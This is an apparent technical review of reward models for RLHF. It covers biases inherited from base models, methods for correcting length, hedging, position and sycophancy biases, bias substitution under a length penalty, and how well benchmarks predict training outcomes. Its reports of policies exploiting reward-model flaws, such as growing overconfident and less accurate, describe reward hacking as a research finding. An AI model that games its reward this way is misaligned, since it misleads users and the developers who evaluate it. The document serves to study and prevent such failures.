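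Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not simply scoring certain words highly regardless of the question. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before post-training.

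To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more data reduced the gap, which had largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards relationships even more strongly than Gemma's, and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings.

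These rankings may persist because few of the training comparisons involve the values being ranked. Training on a dataset full of coding questions and recipe requests does little to change how the model ranks love and freedom, so its initial ranking largely remains. If so, a developer who cares about a particular value would do better to collect comparisons that involve it than to collect more comparisons of every kind.

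The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and the study did not train policies to test whether the difference persists in full responses. Christian and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found similar patterns in answers of several words. A developer can check for inherited preferences by training two reward models from different language models on the same comparisons and running the paired-answer test on both. If their excess preferences differ by more than those of reward models from repeated runs with the same language model, the comparisons alone cannot explain the difference.

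## Correcting a known bias, and checking that it has not moved

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates a feature such as length can correct for it in the training comparisons, the model's structure, the finished score, or the internal activations that produce the score. Each method can reduce the bias it targets, but features are correlated in real text, so correcting for one can affect others. For example, shorter answers tend to contain fewer hedges, so a correction for length can also change how confident a policy sounds.

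### Corrections during training

The most direct approach is to change the comparisons so that the feature no longer predicts the label. As Lamparth and colleagues describe it, RRM, a method from 2025, does this by pairing each prompt with existing answers to other prompts and applying the rule that an answer written for a different prompt loses. A bulleted guide to pruning roses can win under its own prompt but loses under a question about mortgages, so bullet points alone cannot explain both labels. RRM is guaranteed to remove the influence of surface features only if the rule is right and the method's causal assumptions are correct. The method also seems poorly suited to flattery, because an answer that flatters one user rarely flatters another, so moving it to a new prompt removes the flattery along with the relevance.

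Other methods rewrite an answer so that one property changes. Examples include Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, which probably overcorrected for structure and sycophancy.

A developer can also change the model's structure. ODIN, a method for length bias, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, so that the policy can train on the quality output alone. It requires the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this requirement. Their model, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers $h$ with which the underlying language model represents a prompt and answer, and encodes it in two parts. The "causal" part, $z^{c}$, is the only one that reaches the reward output. The other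 part, $z^{nc}$, is meant to hold irrelevant attributes. The training loss for the encoder is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, computed from $z^{c}$ alone. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second scorer that tries to predict the annotator's choice from $z^{nc}$. The second scorer learns to reduce this loss, but the encoder learns to increase it because the term has a minus sign, so that $z^{nc}$ ends up useless for predicting preferences.

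Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better policies in mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But it is not obvious why the method should remove a spurious correlation, since nothing in the loss identifies a feature as spurious. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, and the second scorer pushes it out of $z^{nc}$ and towards the part that sets the reward. Only the limit on information counteracts this, because it penalizes the model for keeping a feature that adds little once better evidence is available.

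### Corrections after training

The simplest correction to a finished reward model is to subtract a penalty from its score. For length, this gives

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the price of 100 tokens. A refinement by Huang and colleagues estimates how the score varies with length in a sample of answers and subtracts the fitted curve. Both are cheap, but they charge a useful paragraph as much as a padded one.

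Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, make the correction inside the reward model. They record the model's final-layer activations, the numbers from which it computes the score, for answers that have a feature and for matching answers that lack it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to unit length, is a direction $p$ that represents the feature. For any new answer with activations $h$, they remove that direction:

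$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The quantity $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of this component to remove, with $\alpha=1$ removing all of it. To correct several biases at once, the researchers make the directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

In a typical scalar reward model, the last step is linear, so the score is $w^{\top}h$ plus a constant. The corrected score is then

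$$r_{\text{null}}=r-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,(w^{\top}p)$$

This is also a penalty, but it depends on how the model represents the feature internally rather than on a word count. If an answer's activations extend 6 units along the length direction and each unit adds 0.2 to the score, the correction subtracts 1.2. If the model penalises length, $w^{\top}p$ is negative and the same formula adds points. The developer therefore does not need to know in advance whether the model rewards or penalises length.

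### Results on length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa language model.

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged about 171 words and the incorrect ones about 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is the original or the expanded version. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after the bias correction.

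| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Expanded, before | Expanded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The older model seemed good at recognising correct solutions only when they were longer than the wrong ones. The correction removed this advantage and left the model's accuracy at about chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Fein and colleagues link this bias to over-correction from training data that developers had curated to stop reward models from favouring long answers. The model that expanded the solutions could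 also have added mistakes, which may explain some of the drop. The correction recovered most of the loss in three of the newer models and made no significant difference to the fourth.

A model's length bias can also depend on the kind of task. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the Allen Institute's model already tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.37, and the correction derived from mathematics raised the correlation to 0.44. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed this increase, though it is not necessarily a fault, since longer answers may deserve higher scores on those prompts.

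The second bias was against expressions of uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers to questions from four collections. The models then preferred the correct answer to a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After the correction, adding the phrase changed this rate by no more than 4 points for every model.

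The correction also removed much of a preference that Fein and colleagues consider desirable, which is to score a direct correct answer above the same answer with a hedge. Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model always did this on the mathematics questions it judged correctly. Afterwards, it did so only 59.9% of the time. It still favoured directness more often on these questions than on those it judged incorrectly (50.8%), which suggests that the correction left some useful information in place.

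The strength of the correction also matters. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it could answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the whole confidence direction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the direction left the correlation unchanged. They suggest that a model with little of this bias represents stated confidence together with real knowledge, so removing one damages the other.

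The third bias was towards answers in particular positions in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics, the older model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four possible positions of the correct option. The correction reduced this to 4.3 points. It had smaller effects on the newer models, and did not improve the Llama-based Skywork model in the multiple-choice format.

None of these corrections reduced general accuracy much. With length, position and uncertainty corrected together, the average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers formally tested only whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, which is a lenient standard because about 5 points separated the five best models on the public ranking.

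### Biases that resist the correction

Sycophancy responded differently. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. When the suggestion was wrong, reward models that would otherwise have picked the right answer sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced agreement with mistaken users, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of siding with a mistaken user fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions that the model had got wrong by itself, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. In mathematics, the correction made the Allen Institute's model follow mistaken users more often and correct ones much less.

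A further test suggests why. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations to separate two kinds of answer, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the newer models, the classifiers separated long solutions from short ones almost perfectly, and removing one direction from the activations lowered the score to between 0.51 and 0.77. The classifiers were much worse at separating agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 before any removal. The activations apparently represent agreement similarly whether or not the user is right, so no single direction contains only the unwanted kind.

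The other resistant bias is towards the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of bias than the earlier tests provide, because it did not control for the quality of the answers, and text typical of a good model may be better. The claim that style resists correction is also based on results from the classifiers, which showed style spread over several directions, rather than on a failed attempt to train a better policy.

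### Selecting answers with the corrected model

To test how the correction affects the answers a policy gives, Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new prompts. They made the correction with a length direction they had derived from similar prompts. On general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons that adjusted for length, a language-model judge preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models, but only 46% of the time for the Allen Institute's model. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from the older model, and the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points.

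Huang and colleagues' calibration reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across the pooled answers to all the general prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for four of the five models the corrected scores favoured shorter answers. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a curve fitted to the pooled data mixes this difference with the effect of length among answers to one prompt. The correlation within a prompt is the relevant one, because selection and training compare answers to the same prompt. In mathematics, the calibration lowered the accuracy of answers chosen by the Allen Institute's model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

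### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure onto another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward was the Llama-based Skywork model's score minus the length penalty given above, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

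| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

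It is less clear how a length penalty makes a policy more confident. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging and that, because reward models favour confident wording, a policy that can no longer raise its reward through length does so through confidence. But the policy might drop hedges simply because they take up space, and lose accuracy because it leaves out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The reward model's bias would then play no part. Training with the same length penalty and a reward model already corrected for its bias against expressing uncertainty would help to separate these explanations. If confidence still rose, shortening alone would be the more likely cause. The two causes would need different remedies.

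There may also have been little length bias to correct. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the same reward model already scored correct mathematical solutions lower when they were longer, and it favoured longer responses to general requests only slightly.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the corrected model. The classification depends on whether the answers improved and whether any other spurious feature changed.

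| True quality of answers | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Bias moved |
| Worse | Over-correction | Bias moved, with harm |

A test set contains existing answers, usually from other language models, and can show that the corrected scores no longer correlate with length on those answers. What happens in training depends on which features are correlated in the policy's own writing, which the test set doesn't measure.

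A simplified case makes the dependence exact. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the features of the starting policy's answers follow a joint normal distribution, and that training reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective. The original reward model gives a bonus $a$ for each unit of length, and the correction removes it. The resulting changes in the policy's average confidence and average quality are

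$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{a\,\rho}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{a\,\sigma}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the covariance between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and $\sigma$ is the covariance between length and true quality. Take $a=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$. If this policy's longer answers are more hesitant, with $\rho=-0.3$, the correction raises confidence by 0.6 units. If they are also better, with $\sigma=0.2$, quality falls by 0.4. For another policy, whose longer answers are equally confident and somewhat worse, the same correction improves quality and leaves confidence alone.

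Lamparth and colleagues prove this. They hold the reward model, the correction, the test set and the true quality of every answer fixed, and construct four starting policies. With one, the correction succeeds; with another, it succeeds but has a side effect; with the third, the bias moves; and with the fourth, the correction goes too far. Every score computed from the test set is identical in all four cases, because nothing in the test set has changed. Adding prompts or measures would not help, nor would knowing perfectly which test answers are better.

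### How far the argument reaches

The proof shows that a fixed test set cannot always distinguish these outcomes, but not how often the outcomes differ in practice. A good test result may still be useful evidence that a correction works.

It also relies on the test answers being independent of the starting policy. If a developer sampled many answers from that policy and knew their true quality, they could estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting the answers to each prompt by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which follows from the solution to the RLHF objective. But when $\beta$ is small, almost all the weight falls on a few high-scoring answers, so the estimate is poor unless training changes the policy only a little. Answers in public benchmarks are not sampled this way, because the benchmarks use the same answers whatever policy a developer intends to train.

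Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, provided the developer can measure true quality and has a complete list of spurious features. Neither is available for open-ended tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured. Deciding which features are spurious also requires judgement. Greater confidence is a fault in a policy that has become less accurate, but it would be an improvement in one that hedges on questions it can answer correctly.

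The training experiment is one example of what the theory allows and does not support a general claim. Its four seeds make chance an unlikely explanation for the result, but it used only one small policy, one reward model, one set of prompts and one kind of penalty. The clearest harm appeared on questions with known answers. Larger policies may be able to answer more of these questions correctly without writing out their reasoning, or may find other ways to shorten their responses.

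Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for model and prompt, they found that answers endorsing the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery. However, the penalty in their own training experiment had no clear effect on flattery, so a correlation in existing answers does not always predict what training will change.

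The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and found none that reported the evidence needed to certify a successful correction. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. Twelve others reported that a trained or selecting policy gave better answers, but not what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers had improved. These gaps in reporting do not show that most corrections fail. The twelve with better answers may well have succeeded, perhaps with side effects that nobody measured.

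### Checking a correction

A developer can check a correction by using the corrected reward model and examining the resulting answers. Best-of-$n$ selection takes the least compute. The developer samples perhaps 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts from the policy that will be trained, then has the original and corrected reward models each choose the best one. Both models choose from the same answers, so any difference between their selections comes from the correction. But selection can only find answers that the policy already gives, so if the correction passes, the developer should also compare two short training runs that differ only in the reward model.

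The first thing to measure is the target feature. For length, this means the average length of the chosen answers and the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. If the correlation has changed sign, that suggests the correction went too far.

The next step is to check the features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and a developer can add any feature for which the paired-answer test found an excess preference. It is best to write the list before looking at the results, because with enough features, one will change by chance.

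Correctness needs a separate test in which the policy answers questions in its own words, since the multiple-choice test in the training experiment did not detect a 15-point decline. With 500 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 4 points, so detecting smaller losses requires more questions. For advice or fiction, people have to compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which. They should have time to check factual claims, because they may otherwise prefer a policy that has only become more confident.

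A correction can shrink or stretch the scores, which has the same effect as changing $\beta$. The developer should therefore compare the spread of scores before and after the correction, and rescale them if it has changed. The outcome also depends on the starting policy, and Lamparth and colleagues advise repeating the check with a second starting policy from a different model family.

If quality has fallen, the developer can repeat the check with weaker corrections. If half the penalty improves the answers but the full penalty makes them worse, the correction was too strong. If even a small penalty makes them worse, the penalized feature was probably a real sign of quality, and the developer needs comparisons that distinguish its useful forms from its useless ones.

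## Testing a reward model, before and during training

Each check described so far tests for one suspected fault. Choosing between reward models, or deciding whether a new one is ready for use, also requires an overall measure. Most developers start by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers that people have already judged. This takes little compute because it needs no training run, but a policy in training will write answers that the fixed set does not contain. Researchers therefore also optimise against the reward model and measure whether the answers really improve.

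### Accuracy on fixed answers

Each test item has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and one or more rejected answers $y^{-}_1,\dots,y^{-}_K$. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the preferred answer above all the others. Over $N$ items,

$$\text{accuracy}\;=\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})>\max_{k}\,r(x_i,y^{-}_{i,k})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) puts the popularity of this measure down largely to convenience, since it requires only preference labels and no direct access to true quality.

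Guessing scores 50% on test items with one rejected answer and 25% on items with three. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would get 73% of the items with three rejected answers right ($0.9^3$) if its three comparisons were independent.

The first widely used collection, *RewardBench* (2024), has one rejected answer per prompt and covers chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 90% on it. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), partly because it has three rejected answers per prompt. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unpublished requests that users of a public chatbot had agreed to share. The table lists its contents and the percentage scores of the best reward model in the paper's ranking and of a general-purpose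 language model acting as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, on which two language models agreed | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is wrong | 77.6 | 89.8 |
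| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | They miss the point, because they answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

For prompts with several right answers ("ties"), such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the score also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The average gives each domain equal weight, so the 102 prompts in the ties domain count as much as the 495 in the focus domain. Scores are comparable only when researchers follow the same procedure. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, leaves out the ties and sets aside 500 of the remaining prompts to develop its method.

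Nearly every rejected answer in RewardBench 2 has an identifiable fault. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can spot errors, evasions and lapses of attention, but not that it can choose well between two sound replies to someone wondering whether to quit a boring job.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which comes closer to that kind of choice. One part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 answers. The wrong answers are the model's own mistakes rather than errors planted by researchers, so they resemble those a reward model has to score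 in training.

In the 2024 results, the best trained reward model agreed with 66.6% of the human votes, and a group of language models judging together agreed with 68.6%. A model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family has since reached 77.3%. Frick and colleagues warn that public test data can leak into training and suggest refreshing the human votes to guard against it.

### How well the scores predict training results

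Frick and colleagues tested whether better scores lead to better policies. They had nine popular reward models each rate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, used the ratings to build nine sets of comparisons, and trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies, without knowing which was which.

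Only five of the nine policies scored higher than the untrained model. The best led it by 38 Arena points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. The other four scored slightly lower than the untrained model, but within the margin of error, so training on those reward models had no effect that voters could detect. The largest reward model by far, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

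Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted this ranking best, with a correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. Both figures are uncertain. With nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine before singling out the best. They had also picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes it hard to separate them by their RewardBench scores. Both the votes in PPE and the votes on the policies came from Chatbot Arena, so a shared preference for a certain style could raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the results for style, the correlation fell slightly.

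They also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average score did. They suggest this is because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any domain, and the average may hide that weakness.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test covering two uses of a reward model. In best-of-16 selection, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Their average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark was much less informative for this use. It helped identify poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

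Some high-scoring reward models did badly in this experiment. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Most of their tests have definite answers, however, so the results provide little evidence about advice or fiction.

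*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already questioned whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts the outcome of training. Gehrmann objects instead that a reward model also encodes an organisation's own policies, such as what its assistant should refuse. A children's publisher and a hospital need different reward models, and neither can learn much from a shared ranking. Each would do better with a few hundred comparisons of its own.

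### Choosing between competent pieces of writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a test of taste in creative writing. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in 51 categories including poems, scripts and advertisements. Two writing instructors drafted outlines for the prompts, and a language model expanded them. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each prompt, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of answers that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

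Eleven expert annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then rated the answers from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant creative work fit for publication, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for correctness and length, so the texts should differ only in writing quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model chose the text that the annotators preferred.

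| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath (7B) | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama, 8B) | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma, 27B) | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 7B) | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B) | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5, 7B) | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

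Scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. The 81.8% in the paper's headline for generative models is one model's score in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and in English the better of them scored no higher than the scalar RM-Mistral. Two generative models of the same size differ by 25 points in English, so writing out the reasoning cannot by itself explain the high score. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those built to reason at length had no consistent advantage.

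The scalar average has problems too. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, and the two Skywork models date from 2024, before the version that leads RewardBench 2. The English results for AceMath and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would rarely match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Without those two rows, the English average for scalar models rises from 52% to 58%, but that average covers only two models.

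Preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched for length. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words (median 962), and rejected ones average 840 (median 792). A reward model that favoured longer texts might do better than chance, and the paper does not report how often the longer text won. The annotators' scale also measured more than creativity, since texts in the wrong language scored 1 point, as did formulaic ones.

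*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes large swings in scores between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Almost all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has 11 pairs and that AceMath got two of them right. We should expect large swings with so few pairs.

Several reward models that did well on general benchmarks were close to guessing when choosing between two competent texts. Training on the right comparisons can help, though perhaps not by much. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model for stories from more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed. It agreed with the screenwriters on 68% of 500 new pairs.

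RewardBench 2 answers are also short, averaging about 300 tokens, while a research report can run to many thousands. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets with expert judgements and has texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. It tests general-purpose language models as judges, not trained reward models, but developers use such judges to label comparisons and supply rewards. Average accuracy for judges such as Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from about 45% to 67%, depending on the judge and the help it received.

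Giving the judges a reference answer or a list of criteria had uneven results. With a reference answer, Qwen3-Max went from 53% to 83% at recognising whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right result. A list of criteria raised its accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%, but lowered it from 72% to 64% on the content of scientific surveys. On creative writing, where no references exist, the judges scored between 51% and 64%, and criteria changed each judge's accuracy by less than 5 points. Newer models may do better, but developers should test them on long texts before using them to judge such texts.

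### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which matter in reinforcement learning because a policy has little reason to change if all its answers earn almost the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured these gaps by the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

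$$V(x)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt. They proved that the training time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t\;\geq\;c\,\bar V^{-1/3}$$

where $\bar V$ is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, and $c$ depends on such things as the size of the improvement and the KL penalty. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the slope that the algorithm follows is nearly flat, and the proof shows that it can't steepen quickly.

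Suppose a policy gives three answers, ordered here from worst to best, with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of the scores is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which puts the last two in the wrong order but gives a variance of 0.17. The minimum training time is about 14 times as long with the first model.

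Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise their variance, so a fair comparison has to put reward models on a common scale. Even then, a reward model may separate excellent answers from terrible ones very well but give nearly equal scores to the mediocre answers that the policy writes.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and others between answers from a public dataset. They built a sixth that ranked everything correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores.

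| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on some of the learned reward models raised true quality faster than training on the true reward. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because of the deliberately flattened model, and Razin and colleagues say the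 relationship can differ with other reward models.

A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched families, although they did not test whether low variance was the cause.

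Best-of-$n$ selection uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. That helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-$n$ results better than they predict training results. Before training, a developer can estimate how much the reward varies among answers to the same prompt by sampling perhaps ten answers to each of several hundred prompts and scoring them.

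### The over-optimisation law

Fixed tests do not show how far a policy can train on a reward model before its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this in a synthetic setup, because measuring the decline directly would have taken too many human labels. A large "gold" reward model labelled comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against them, and used the gold model to measure true quality.

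They described the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With $R$ as the gain in true quality, the formulas for best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

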